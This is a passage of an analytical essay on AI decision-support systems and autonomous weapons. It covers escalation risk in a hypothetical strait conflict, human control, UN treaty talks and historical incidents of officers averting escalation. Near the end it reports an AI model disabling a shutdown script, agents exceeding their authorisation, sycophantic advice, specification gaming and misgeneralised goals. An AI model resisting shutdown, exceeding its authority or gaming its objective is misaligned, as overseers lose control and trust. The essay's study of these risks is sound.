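The officer sees two ways of bombing the mainland and one way of jamming it. Moving away is not shown because it fails the 70 per cent test, and no column the officer sees covers the risk of a wider war. Suppose the staff deduct 10 points for each percentage point of risk that an action starts a wider war, and put that risk at 3 per cent for either strike, 1 per cent for jamming and half a per cent for moving away. The last column shows the resulting scores. Moving away now ranks first, but its lead is too small to settle the choice. If the risk from the missile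 strike were 2 per cent, that strike would score 68 and lead again.

Whoever made an open strait the measure of success also set the officer's objective, and that choice matters more than the calculations that followed. If the government now wants only a ceasefire, every score in the table is based on the wrong objective.

Other habits of mind have the same effect. Project Ploughshares quotes researchers at the University of Southern Denmark who think that people shown only one or a few options find it hard to choose anything else. It also cites Marta Bo and Jessica Dorsey's point that people tend to act even when doing nothing would turn out better. A list of things to do will encourage that tendency. Filler adds that when a system predicts an imminent attack with high confidence, leaders may feel the technology compels them to strike.

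When the commander signs, he becomes formally responsible for an escalation risk that nobody weighed. The engineers assumed that a commander would consider the politics, and the commander assumed that the top-ranked option had passed every important test. Filler calls this kind of process a "moral car wash", in which leaders pass a decision through layers of computation and then feel that they did not quite make it. He also warns that senior leaders can plead ignorance and let the operator take the blame.

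### What might help

Training is the usual remedy, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend it for operators, commanders and technical staff. But the Patriot crew's training taught them to trust the system. Horowitz and Kahn's curve also suggests that a short course could do harm, by giving wary officers just the amount of knowledge at which people defer most. Exercises in which the first-ranked option is sometimes disastrous would probably help more than lectures. For the strait, instructors could plant a recommendation that would win the sea battle but wreck a ceasefire, and see who approves it.

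A display of the system's uncertainty would help if it showed separate estimates for the target's identity, the strike's chance of success and the enemy's likely response. "95 per cent" beside the radar battery may mean that the software has identified the type of radar with high confidence, but an officer in a hurry could easily read it as confidence in the strike. For the enemy's response, the accurate entry may be "unknown", which is safer than an unsupported number because the officer has to think about it. Filler fears that forecasts create false precision and so lower the threshold for attacking first.

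Staffs could also require the list to include alternatives such as holding fire, moving away and asking a higher headquarters, but the software could still rank them last with very low scores. Human staffs have long known how to get around such a rule by adding options no one would choose. Henry Kissinger joked that officials would offer a president nuclear war, surrender and the present policy, leaving him one real choice. It would be better for the officer to write down what he would do before he sees the ranking, which takes a few minutes and gives him his own judgment to compare with it.

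Of the possible remedies, a separate escalation estimate deals most directly with the problem in the strait. People with no stake in the strait's score would assess how the enemy is likely to see a strike on its mainland, what limits the government has set and whether the government's aim has changed. They could use software too, but a second copy of the same model might well repeat the first one's mistake. The officer would receive their estimate alongside the ranking, with the name of the person entitled to accept the risk. Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose something close to that last step. They want a named individual in the chain of command to be accountable for each engagement in which AI generates targets or recommends lethal force.

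All this takes time, and a staff that handled dozens of targets a day could not do it for each one. Nor would it need to, because few strikes threaten to widen a war. A simple map check could hold any target on the enemy mainland for a separate estimate. The check would miss sensitive targets elsewhere, such as a ship carrying a foreign delegation, so officers would still have to be able to stop a strike that it allowed.

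In the staff version, the officer would see the missile strike ranked first and marked as the first attack on the mainland, with an estimated 1 to 5 per cent risk of a wider war. He would also see the option of moving the boats. If he still favoured the strike, he would have to refer it to someone authorised to accept that risk, who might approve it. For boats that might lose contact, the commander has to complete these steps before they sail.

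## The case for reserving escalation-sensitive choices for people

Supporters of the third position want to require that a strike on the radar battery be referred to a person with the authority to risk a wider war, who must decide on that particular strike knowing what is happening that day. They would forbid anyone from replacing this referral with a software setting. By contrast, a commander who treats the boats as tools may decide months ahead that they can attack the mainland, so long as he answers for the result.

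The Cuban missile crisis suggests why the timing of these decisions matters. On 23 October 1962 President Kennedy and his advisers agreed that if a Soviet missile shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over Cuba, US aircraft would destroy the missile site responsible. Four days later a missile brought down a U-2 spy plane and killed its pilot, Rudolf Anderson. Some advisers wanted to strike, but Kennedy held off to give diplomacy another day, and the next morning the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw his missiles. The plan was sensible when Kennedy's group made it and covered the event exactly, so an automatic system ordered to follow it would have bombed the site.

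### A political decision

An attack that may widen a war endangers millions of people who had no say in it. If a government has any right to impose that danger on its citizens, the right depends on their power to demand reasons from its leaders and remove them from office. Software can output reasons for a choice, but citizens cannot vote it out, and it has no stake in the outcome.

Few leaders lose office for starting a war, dictators hardly answer to anyone, and after a general war there might be no parliament left to hold an inquiry. Most of the benefit of accountability therefore has to come before the decision. A leader who expects hostile questions has a reason to ask his advisers those questions first, and the advisers have to defend their answers in front of rivals.

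The person deciding should also feel what is at stake. In 1981 Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor, proposed putting the American nuclear launch codes in a capsule beside a volunteer's heart. The volunteer would accompany the president and carry a large knife. To get the codes, the president would have to kill the volunteer with it. Friends in the Pentagon told Fisher the idea was terrible because it might distort the president's judgement. But a president who cannot face killing one person has perhaps not understood an order that would kill millions. Arkin and others count a machine's lack of fear as an advantage, and it may be one when a frightened crew would shoot first, but in a decision about general war, fear is partly an accurate response to the facts.

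### What makes human control meaningful

Requiring a person's approval achieves little if the person only presses a button. For this reason Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons law, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" to the debate on autonomous weapons in 2013. The phrase caught on partly because governments could endorse it while disagreeing about what it meant.

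In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control. Under the tracking condition, a system's behaviour must change when the reasons that matter to the people responsible for it change. Under the tracing condition, at least one person must understand what the system can do and recognise their own responsibility for it. Autonomous boats deployed in a strait would fail the tracking condition if they carried on as before after their government settled for a ceasefire line. They could still meet the tracing condition if their commander understood the software well and accepted responsibility for its actions. A force could therefore know who was responsible for a strike even though the government no longer wanted it.

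In 2021, Daniele Amoroso, an international lawyer, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher of science, gave three reasons for keeping a person in control of a weapon. The person acts as a fail-safe if the weapon malfunctions, ensures that someone is accountable, and ensures that a moral agent makes decisions about life and death. With another lawyer, Diego Mauri, they have since extended the demand for meaningful human control to decision-support systems. This extension makes sense because an officer who must approve a strike can still be a poor fail-safe, either through automation bias or because the options he is given leave out the risk of a wider war.

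When a strike could cause escalation, the person serving as a fail-safe has to catch malfunctions and also notice when a lawful, accurate strike would start a larger war.

People who want to reserve choices for humans disagree about which ones. Some would reserve only the use of nuclear weapons, others any decision to go to war, and others every attack that kills.

### Nuclear use

Several nuclear powers have accepted the narrowest demand, that people control the use of nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep people in control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that human beings should keep control over that decision.

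No other mistake could do as much harm as a wrong decision to launch missiles, and the decision is so rare that involving a person has few drawbacks. Leaders also find it easier to promise human control here than to make most other promises, because it protects their own power over their gravest decision.

The Lima statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the software that might detect an incoming attack, estimate its size and rank the possible responses. A president with ten minutes to choose from such a list would control the decision only in a limited sense. The 2022 promise is broader because it includes the actions that inform the decision, but China did not join it. Russia joined neither statement. Neither is a treaty or includes a way to verify compliance.

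American law goes only slightly further. In the defence act it passed in December 2024, Congress declared it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human action, but a declaration of policy is weaker than a prohibition. A 2023 bill from Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu would have barred funding for any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass it as a standalone law.

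### The decision to go to war

Toni Erskine and Steven Miller think the debate about military AI has concentrated too much on the battlefield. *Computer says, “war”* (Erskine and Miller, 2026), their introduction to a collection on AI and the decision to go to war, describes two ways existing systems could affect that decision. In the first, automated self-defence could start a war that no leader chose, as uncrewed aircraft or submarines react to one another or software responds to a cyberattack. In the second, leaders still decide, but they rely on the predictions and recommendations of a system that has replaced some of their human advisers.

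Erskine and Miller expect AI to contribute more directly to these decisions soon, and regard this as inevitable. Such products are already on sale. The American company Scale AI has promoted a version of Meta's Llama model for planning military operations and studying an adversary's weaknesses. OpenAI dropped its general ban on military uses in January 2024 but kept a ban on developing weapons. In February 2025, Google removed its pledge not to build AI for weapons.

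Erskine and Miller worry most that leaders will cede responsibility. People who talk to a fluent machine tend to credit it with judgement, and a leader who does so may defer to its advice or let it take the blame. They say that language models cannot deliberate or reflect and only predict the next symbol in a series. Many AI researchers would dispute that, but the argument about responsibility does not depend on it, because even a system that reasoned as well as a foreign minister could not take responsibility for a decision by resigning.

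Existing law supports reserving escalation-sensitive choices for people, at least in spirit. The UN Charter forbids states to use force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, an American president must report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities. Both rules were written on the assumption that a person chose to fight and can explain why.

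Taken literally, however, a rule about going to war would not cover the strait case, because the war there has already begun and the boats would be widening it. A first attack on the enemy's mainland raises the same questions as starting a war, and sometimes graver ones, since two states that have been fighting over a strait may suddenly be fighting for their survival. A sensible rule would therefore cover any step that takes a war past a limit the government has been observing. Lawyers would find that harder to draft than a rule about the first shot, because wartime limits are often unstated and governments like to keep them vague.

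### Every lethal attack

The broadest demand comes mainly from humanitarian organisations. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty International and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, calls for a treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the others. Its reasons include unlawful killings, indiscriminate attacks, biased algorithms and the loss of accountability. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty that bans weapons designed or used to target people directly. An ICRC working paper (2026) also proposes restricting other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. They could not be used against a bridge or a house, which becomes a target only through the way an army uses it.

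These proposals would protect civilians but do little about escalation. A radar battery is military by nature, so an autonomous boat that attacked it would pass the ICRC's test even if the attack started a general war.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington advocacy group, made a related demand in April 2026 out of concern for military effectiveness. It wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks. Commanders could waive the requirement, and defences that have to react at once would be exempt. Older weapons such as the Patriot follow rules that engineers wrote and can trace, but newer ones learn their rules from data and may fail without warning in settings unlike that data. A model trained on aerial pictures of Houston, for example, would do badly over Russia. An enemy can cause such failures on purpose. The group also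 wants suppliers to document each system's tests, training data and known ways of failing before the Pentagon signs a contract.

The group wants Congress to act soon because once a weapon is in service, its makers and users will resist a redesign. That seems right, but the group's time limit is much less convincing. According to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”. Rusia a blocat la ONU tratatul*, a Romanian account of the Guardian's reporting, the Pentagon hit more than 1,000 targets in Iran on the first day of the war. At five seconds per target, one officer could approve 1,000 targets in 83 minutes. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had a full minute for one target.

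Five seconds might be enough for an officer to stop an obvious mistake, such as a boat aiming at a ferry, but not to consider how the enemy's leaders would see an attack on their mainland. A separate problem is that the waiver lets an operational commander remove the human decision, even though that commander may have no authority to accept the risk of general war. A statute written with escalation in mind would require a shorter delay for most attacks and approval from someone much more senior for a few. Congress currently requires annual reports on the Pentagon's approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, but this requirement does not give anyone a veto.

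### The UN talks

States have discussed a treaty for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In 2023 they gave an expert group three years to agree on what an instrument might contain, "without prejudging its nature", a phrase that the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* quotes. That wording let opponents of a treaty take part without conceding that there would be one.

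The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript of its chair's remarks to a preparatory meeting. The report describes an autonomous weapon by what it can do, whatever its designers intended. An automatic and unofficial United Nations transcript of a session just before the adoption records the chair's explanation that, for a weapon to be limited to a "specific group of targets", the people planning the attack must pick out the group themselves, such as a particular formation. If they name only a class of targets and the weapon finds the members, it counts as autonomous. Boats ordered to attack "coastal radars" would count, much as they would under the American directive.

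The report is weaker on what people must do. *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2026), the group's working draft, contained a paragraph on "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The final text still refers to control and human judgement, but Turkey stated for the record that it reads these words as adding nothing to existing law and as not requiring constant human control. РБК-Україна's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, a Ukrainian news report, says that American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending the text in September and removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before an attack. That requirement would have come closest to helping in the strait, although confirming that the target was a battery would not have been enough.

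The Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November, had to decide what to do next. Magnus Løvold, who followed the drafts closely, works for Lex International, a fund that favours a treaty. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a clear majority at first backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the draft called only for negotiating "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both the word "negotiate" and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions, and by half past three both were gone. The conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

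The expert group now has two years to do this and to recommend what legal status the instrument should have. Yeni Şafak's *Cenevre'de ölümcül otonom silahlar için mutabakat sağlandı* reports that the conference president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, said afterwards that states would decide at the end whether the instrument would be binding, non-binding or a mixture. The UN's draft final report was less detailed, according to EconoTimes' *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear* (2026), which was written before the last night's bargaining. The draft recorded a final declaration, the expert group's estimated costs for 2027 and a place for autonomous weapons on the agenda of a 2028 meeting, without blaming any government for the deadlock.

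Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Both have a point. The group had been collecting elements for an instrument and will now write one, but each of the 128 parties can still veto its content and its legal force.

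Russia was the main obstacle. Its foreign ministry spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, said it was "premature" to develop restrictions or bans. The United States preferred a non-binding instrument. It largely wants each state to impose its own controls in line with the law of war, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a summary of Guardian reporting. Diplomats told the Guardian that the Americans, unlike the Russians, had looked for a compromise. During the conference, the United States also said that Trump and Xi had talked that week about the need for human control of autonomous weapons.

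China was among the states that supported a new protocol or were open to one, but that may commit it to less than it seems. In a 2022 paper for the same talks, China called autonomous weapons unacceptable only if they combined several features, including being impossible to stop once started, and few armed forces would want to buy such a weapon.

According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that want a treaty and asked for one within a year. In October, 163 states had voted for negotiations in a General Assembly committee. The positions of France and Germany are less clear. They joined a call on 22 October for a strict negotiating mandate, but the Guardian's account of the conference lists them, with Britain, among the states that opposed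 a binding law.

Treaty supporters have other routes. Stop Killer Robots (2026) points to Article 8 of the convention, which lets a majority of the parties, 65 or more, call a negotiating conference open to all states. States could also negotiate a separate treaty outside the convention, as they did to ban cluster munitions in 2008. Either route could produce a stronger text, though probably without Russia or the United States. A treaty about protecting civilians would also have to cover escalation to help in the strait.

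### When nobody can be reached

If a person must make the decision, the enemy can stop the boats by jamming the link to that person. Americans for Responsible Innovation call lost communications the strongest operational case for autonomy. They also think it shows the danger most clearly, because nobody can recall a weapon that has gone wrong out of contact. A government can limit the boats by place, as it can by time with permissions that expire, letting them fight at sea but forbidding them to attack the shore.

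It might lose the boats that way, but a crew aboard would not prevent the loss, because a captain has no more authority to start a general war than the software. The rule therefore has to reserve the choice for someone with that authority, although its supporters sometimes write as though any human in the loop would do.

Supporters also disagree about permission given in advance. A strict supporter would reject Eisenhower's instructions, because no president would have decided on the particular attack. A more moderate supporter would accept them if a person with the necessary authority signed them for a narrow case and a short period. Kennedy's plan for the missile sites shows how short that period may need to be, since the plan had to be reconsidered after four days.

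The Soviet Union kept people in the decision to launch a nuclear retaliation, even when planning for an attack it expected to kill its leaders. According to David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), Soviet planners considered a fully automatic system but rejected it and built Perimeter instead. Perimeter allowed officers in a deep bunker to launch rockets that would broadcast firing orders to the surviving missiles. They could do so if the leadership had switched the system on in a crisis, they had lost contact with Moscow, and instruments had registered nuclear explosions. The officers would have known little beyond their instrument readings, so their control would have been limited, but the Soviet leadership apparently preferred that to full automation.

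### Rivals and verification

A rival may refuse to accept the same limits. This is a serious problem for a rule that a person must approve every lethal attack, because a force that pauses before each shot may lose to one that does not. It matters much less for nuclear use, because a state that keeps software from launching its nuclear missiles lowers its own risk of a war by mistake, whatever its rival does. The same is largely true of attacks that would widen a war, provided the state can still shoot down incoming missiles automatically. The state might lose some surprise by waiting an hour for a minister to decide, but it would also avoid a general war that the minister would have refused.

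Verification is harder because an inspector can count missile silos but cannot tell from the outside of a drone whether a person approves its attacks, and a software update can change this overnight. States could keep secure records of who authorised each attack, but few would show them to an enemy. Armies have mostly avoided blinding laser weapons even though the CCW's 1995 protocol on them has no inspections, but they gave up little by doing so, and autonomous weapons are worth far more to them. Unverified promises are most believable where breaking them would bring little gain, which again favours the narrower rules. A legislature can check its own country's forces more easily, because it can demand the records and question the people who signed them. Washington and Beijing will have a channel for AI incidents, but neither side can use it to see how the other's weapons make decisions.

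### People escalate too

People have started every war so far, so it is fair to ask why they should be trusted with escalation-sensitive choices. Supporters of human control often cite Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when satellites reported five incoming American missiles. He judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more. He was right, and the satellites had probably mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches. But a different officer might have followed the manual and reported an attack. One good decision is weak evidence of how people usually behave, and it is easy to find people who made bad decisions under such pressure.

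The case for reserving the choice for people does not depend on their being wiser than machines on average. If software could predict an adversary's reactions better than any adviser, a leader would be negligent not to consult it, but would still have to decide whether the country should run the predicted risk.

The U-2 shootdown over Cuba is also a case of people escalating. Soviet officers on the island gave the order to fire without permission from Moscow, after failing to reach their commanding general. They were competent and on the spot, but they came close to provoking an American air strike. They had no part in the negotiations, and the Soviet defence minister later told the command in Cuba that it had been too hasty because an agreement was already taking shape.

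## Can an AI system do what a good subordinate does when orders no longer fit?

The Soviet officers who shot down the U-2 did not know how close the negotiations were to success. No headquarters can keep every unit informed of such developments, so armed forces rely on their people to cope when orders no longer fit events. Doctrine praises initiative and discipline but seldom spells out what coping involves. A good subordinate interprets an order in light of its purpose, notices when an assumption behind it has failed, reports the problem and asks for guidance, delays or refuses if obeying would do harm that the superior never wanted, and accepts a changed order.

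In four well-known incidents, officers used these abilities when Russian and Western forces might have clashed. People have simplified all four stories in retelling them, but the more complicated versions are a better guide to what a machine would have to do.

### Syria, 2017

Plana's paper for CNAS credits American advisers with averting a crisis by deciding not to shoot down Russian aircraft that were bombing their Syrian partners. Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, the coalition commander, gave a more modest account the next day in a briefing that PJ Media's *General* (2017) quotes at length. Russian and Syrian aircraft had bombed villages near al-Bab, apparently in the belief that Islamic State still held them. Islamic State had left, and the US-backed Syrian Arab Coalition had moved in. The advisers saw the strikes from four or five kilometres away. The Russians stopped after "some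 quick calls" through the deconfliction channels, which the United States and Russia used to keep their forces from colliding.

Nothing Townsend said in those passages suggests that anyone considered firing at the aircraft. The Los Angeles Times (2017) reported that the Americans were out of immediate danger, which gave them less reason to fire. Plana may have had other sources, but the public record shows that somebody recognised a probable mistake and told people who could stop it, which is a plainer skill than heroic restraint. Russia's defence ministry denied bombing the places the Americans had named, so the call apparently worked even though the two governments could not agree in public that anything had happened.

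### Submarine B-59, 1962

According to evidence collected by the National Security Archive (2022), the Soviet submarine B-59 surfaced on the night of 27 October, the day of the U-2 shootdown, because its batteries were exhausted. Its captain, Valentin Savitsky, climbed to the conning tower and met searchlights, cannon fire and aircraft passing 20 to 30 metres overhead. In the simpler popular version, American depth charges drive Savitsky to order a nuclear attack, three officers vote, and one of them, Vasily Arkhipov, averts nuclear war by voting no.

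Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the same brigade, said in 2012 that Savitsky thought war had begun. Savitsky called for an urgent dive and ordered the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway, so he could not get below quickly. Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, was still on the tower. He saw that the Americans were signalling, called Savitsky back and calmed him down, and the order never reached the torpedo officer.

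Ketov was not aboard. Vadim Orlov, who was aboard but not on the tower, said the captain's outburst came earlier, while the submarine was still underwater and charges were exploding around it. Arkhipov spoke publicly about the incident only once, in 1997, and avoided the nuclear question and his own role. Savitsky fairly clearly mistook harassment for an attack, but it is much less certain how close he came to firing.

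Savitsky believed he was at war, and a captain at war could use his weapons, so he was not defying his orders. Arkhipov therefore had to correct that belief rather than argue about an order, and he had time to do it partly because a man standing in a stairway delayed Savitsky.

### Petrov, 1983

Stanislav Petrov also faced a false belief, this one produced by a computer. When the satellites reported five American missiles, he told his superiors that the alarm was false, well before he could be sure. He later put the odds that it was real at about even. In *The Dead Hand*, Hoffman describes him as an engineer who had worked on the warning system and knew that the military had rushed it into service. Petrov also knew that ground radars, which were independent of the satellites, showed nothing.

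Most details come from Petrov himself, and his importance is open to dispute. In 2006 the Russian mission to the United Nations said that neither country would have decided on nuclear use from a single source of data. If so, his superiors would have waited for the radars whatever he told them. But that statement suited the Russian government, and leaders with minutes to decide don't always follow procedure. At the least, Petrov spared them a false report of an attack during one of the tensest years of the Cold War. His job was to report, and he reported his own judgement along with what the screen showed.

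### Pristina airfield, 1999

On 11 June 1999 a NATO force under the British general Mike Jackson was waiting in Macedonia to enter Kosovo as peacekeepers the next morning. A column of about 250 Russian troops set off from Bosnia for Pristina, Kosovo's capital, without NATO's agreement. General Wesley Clark, the American who commanded NATO's forces in Europe, ordered Jackson to seize Pristina's airfield before the Russians got there.

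*Pristina* (Gareth, 2026), a popular account that draws on Jackson's later writing, describes what Jackson did next. He began to prepare an air assault, though he thought it would break the truce with the Serbs and might strand his paratroopers. He also rang Clark's deputy, General Rupert Smith, who pointed out that the operation went beyond the force's UN mandate, so national contingents could consult their governments and decline. France declined, and the Americans offered six helicopters but no ground troops. Jackson threw his badge of rank on the table and resolved to resign if Clark insisted. Clark then told him that President Yeltsin had promised President Clinton to withdraw the column, and that they would wait. By the next morning the Russians held the airfield.

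Jackson famously told Clark that he would not start a third world war for him, but accounts differ on when. Fox (1999), in *GEN. STRANGELOVE AND THE WIMPS*, connects the remark with the plan for an air assault and adds that Jackson "did not exactly refuse the order". Forces News' *Gen Sir Mike Jackson* and Jackson's memoir, *Soldier*, connect it with a later order to block the runway. Downing Street admitted only to "discussions" at the time, according to The Irish Times' *`Clash of the generals' hints at US, British tensions*.

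Jackson acted on more than his conscience. He had what NATO calls operational control, which Fox explains as authority to give orders only for the mission the governments had endorsed. The question went up through Admiral James Ellis, Jackson's immediate superior, to Washington. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs conferred with his British counterpart, and they decided not to back Clark. People with authority over the risk of fighting Russia had now made the decision, in line with the American risk manual.

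Junior officers faced the same problem on the ground. Captain James Blunt recalled a radio order to "overpower" about 200 Russians. His unit claimed the message was garbled, asked again, got the same answer, and waited. The officers agreed to query the order one last time and to risk a court martial if the answer stood. Jackson then came on the radio and told them to hold their position and spread out around the airfield, which they did. This account relies on Blunt's memory of a confused day, but Adrian Freer, the British brigadier at the airfield, also remembers a tense stand-off. In Prishtina Insight's *British Brigadier Recalls ‘World War Three’ Moment in Kosovo*, he said a shooting war "could have escalated very easily".

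Refusing orders carries risks. Senator John Warner, who chaired the committee that questioned the American chiefs that September, objected to "second-guessing at every level of command". He had a point, since a force would be useless if all its captains second-guessed their orders. Waiting worked partly because Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria closed their airspace to Russian reinforcements. If hundreds more Russian troops had landed that week, historians might have concluded that Clark had read the situation correctly.

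### How machines compare

A fielded weapon has almost no access to the purpose of an order. The Israeli Harpy checks whether a signal matches the kind of radar it is built to attack. If a ship's radar and a mainland radar both match and lie in its search area, it cannot tell them apart. A system built on a language model could do better, since it can read the commander's written intent. It might infer, without being told, that the goal of keeping a strait open rules out sinking a neutral tanker there.

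Explaining an order correctly is only part of what a commander needs from a system. Stanford FSI's *Who Holds the Reins?* raises separate questions about whether machines can understand intent as people do, build it into a decision, maintain it throughout, and consider how an adversary will perceive it. A model could summarise the commander's written intent perfectly before a naval patrol and still act against it on the third day. Testers would have to examine what the model does over time as well as how well it explains the order.

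A fielded weapon can detect a failed assumption only if its designers thought to check for it, as they might for low fuel, a lost link or the edge of an area. A language model could also list the assumptions behind an order and look for signs that one has failed, but those signs have to reach it. Petrov could doubt the satellites because he had another source. Annett and Giordano warn that when the data systems that informed a decision also report its effects, people infer results they have not observed, and errors compound. The sensors on the boats in the strait can detect ships, radars and missiles, but however well the software reasons, they cannot detect that a cabinet has just settled for a ceasefire line.

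Software should be good at reporting and asking questions while the communications link holds. It can send a message at once, without embarrassment, and a language model can explain in a sentence why the orders may no longer fit instead of sending a fault code. But the message may tell the commander what he or she wants to hear. Rosen and Anderson-Samways list this tendency, called sycophancy, among the failures that researchers have seen in experiments with advanced models. If a commander asks whether the plan still fits and plainly hopes that it does, the system may give a well-written assurance that it does, even when it doesn't.

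Any weapon with an abort function can delay when a stated condition fails. But very fast systems also remove the accidental pauses that helped in the human cases, such as the delay on the B-59's stairway. Clark's written order could not take effect until he had spoken to Jackson by video, and setting up the call left time to telephone Smith and hear from Paris. Annett and Giordano call this kind of delay friction and think AI is gradually removing it.

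A language model can refuse a bad order outright, but it can also refuse a good one, and an enemy can feed it false evidence to make it do so. A commander may also be unable to tell a sound objection from a malfunction. Jackson's superiors knew he was serious because he was ready to end a career of almost forty years, whereas software gives up nothing by refusing. A force could limit the damage by letting the system refuse to fire but never refuse an order to stop.

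The last ability, accepting a changed order, ought to be the easiest for a machine. Jackson's paratroopers prepared for an air assault, stood down and joined the road column within a day, and software should be able to make a similar switch. But some weapons, such as the original Harpy, take no instructions after launch. In 2025 Palisade Research, an American group that studies AI risks, gave several language models a series of tasks and then a notice that the computer would shut down. OpenAI's o3 disabled the shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs, even though its instructions told it to allow the shutdown. Those models are now old and the setting was artificial, but a commander would find a 7 per cent failure rate alarming in a weapon. In several incidents in 2026, AI agents also went beyond what their operators had authorised.

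### The objective as written and the objective as meant

A system can fail less visibly if the objective it pursues was never quite the one its commander had in mind. Developers usually train a system by rewarding some measurable result. In 2016 OpenAI researchers trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, assuming that this would lead it to win races. Instead, it found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely, hitting the same three targets while catching fire and crashing into other boats. It scored about 20 per cent more than human players without ever finishing the race.

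Researchers call this specification gaming, in which a system exploits a difference between the written objective and the intended one. Rosen and Anderson-Samways give a military example, in which a decision-support system learns to favour low-value targets because they are easy to confirm. In the strait, staff might measure success by the number of merchant ships that pass each day. The boats could raise that number by hurrying ships through under fire.

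In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is right, but the system learns a goal that matches the intended one only under training conditions. Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed this in 2022 with another video game, in which a character collects a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the experimenters moved it, the character usually ran past the coin to the right-hand end, jumping over obstacles as skilfully as before, because it had learned to go right.

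A misgeneralised goal is dangerous because the system pursues it skilfully. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a system rewarded for advice that fits existing doctrine, which then does badly against an enemy with irregular tactics. That could be plain incompetence, which officers have some chance of spotting. The failure would be harder to spot in a boat with a misgeneralised goal, because the boat would still sail and aim well while doing the wrong thing.

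Suppose the boats train in 10,000 simulated patrols, and the only radars that threaten them are on enemy ships. "Keep the strait open without widening the war" and "destroy any radar that locks on" lead to the same actions in every run. A boat that has learned either goal gets a perfect score, and another 10,000 patrols of the same kind would not show which one it had learned. The goals first lead to different actions when a battery on the mainland locks on, while the link is down and the boat is carrying live missiles. Testers can avoid this particular problem by putting radars ashore in some runs, but only if they think of that case beforehand.

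Language models may be less prone to such crude errors because their training data includes a great deal of text about what people mean when they give instructions. But testers see only behaviour, and a model that behaves well in every exercise may still have learned to do what pleases the exercise staff.

### Holding on too long and changing course unasked

When orders no longer fit, a subordinate can go wrong by pursuing an aim the government has dropped, as Onoda did on Lubang for almost thirty years, or by replacing the government's aim with his own, as MacArthur tried to do in Korea. The principle of maintenance of the aim, which requires a force to resist diversion, guards only against MacArthur's error. Onoda followed that principle, and so would a boat that struck the mainland after its government had settled for a ceasefire line.

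Most attempts to fix one error make the other more likely. If engineers make the boats follow their instructions more strictly, so that no tempting target or false broadcast diverts them, the boats also become less likely to respond to a real change of policy. If engineers make the boats quicker to treat circumstances as changed, the boats will sometimes do so wrongly. A Stanford FSI author describes the human ability at stake as knowing when a choice "needs to be maintained or altered". No setting between strict and flexible can supply that ability, because the right answer depends on facts about the government that the boats cannot observe.

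The principle is weaker still if the boat has learned a misgeneralised goal, because an instruction to maintain the aim protects a commander only if the system has the aim he gave it. The boat's behaviour would show no change of aim, since it would have been pursuing the goal it learned all along.

### Human subordinates fail too

Supporters of delegation can fairly object that this compares machines with an ideal officer. Savitsky panicked despite being a trained captain, and the officers in Cuba fired without permission. People mostly retell the incidents that ended well, so nobody knows how often a real subordinate in Arkhipov's place would have stayed calm. A machine that did the right thing nine times in ten might do better than an average crew that is tired.

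An AI system might be able to do this. But Savitsky's mistake did not settle the matter, because the man beside him had a different temperament and a different view of the same lights. Clark's order likewise passed through Smith, Ellis, Jackson and several governments. Chains of command tolerate fallible people partly by making them depend on one another, and boats that have lost their communications link have nobody to depend on. An average score would also hide where a system fails. If its failures cluster in unfamiliar situations, it could do better than human crews on nearly every patrol and still do worse on the one that could widen the war.

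A better reply is that the boats may not need these abilities. If orders expire automatically, the software does not have to work out when they are out of date.

### Authority that lapses

An expiry rule makes a permission lapse after a set time, outside a set area, or on loss of contact. Someone then has to renew the permission, which gives commanders back some of the authority that would otherwise rest with whoever configured the software. The boats need only a clock and a chart to apply the rule, and because it can only remove permissions, it gives them no way to adopt a new aim.

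It is harder to decide how long a permission should last. Let q be the chance in any hour that the government changes its aim, and T the number of hours a permission remains valid after contact ends. The chance that the aim changes during those hours is 1 − (1 − q)^T. The table uses invented values of q for an ordinary week of fighting and for a week of ceasefire talks, and assumes that the enemy can jam the link for 24 hours.

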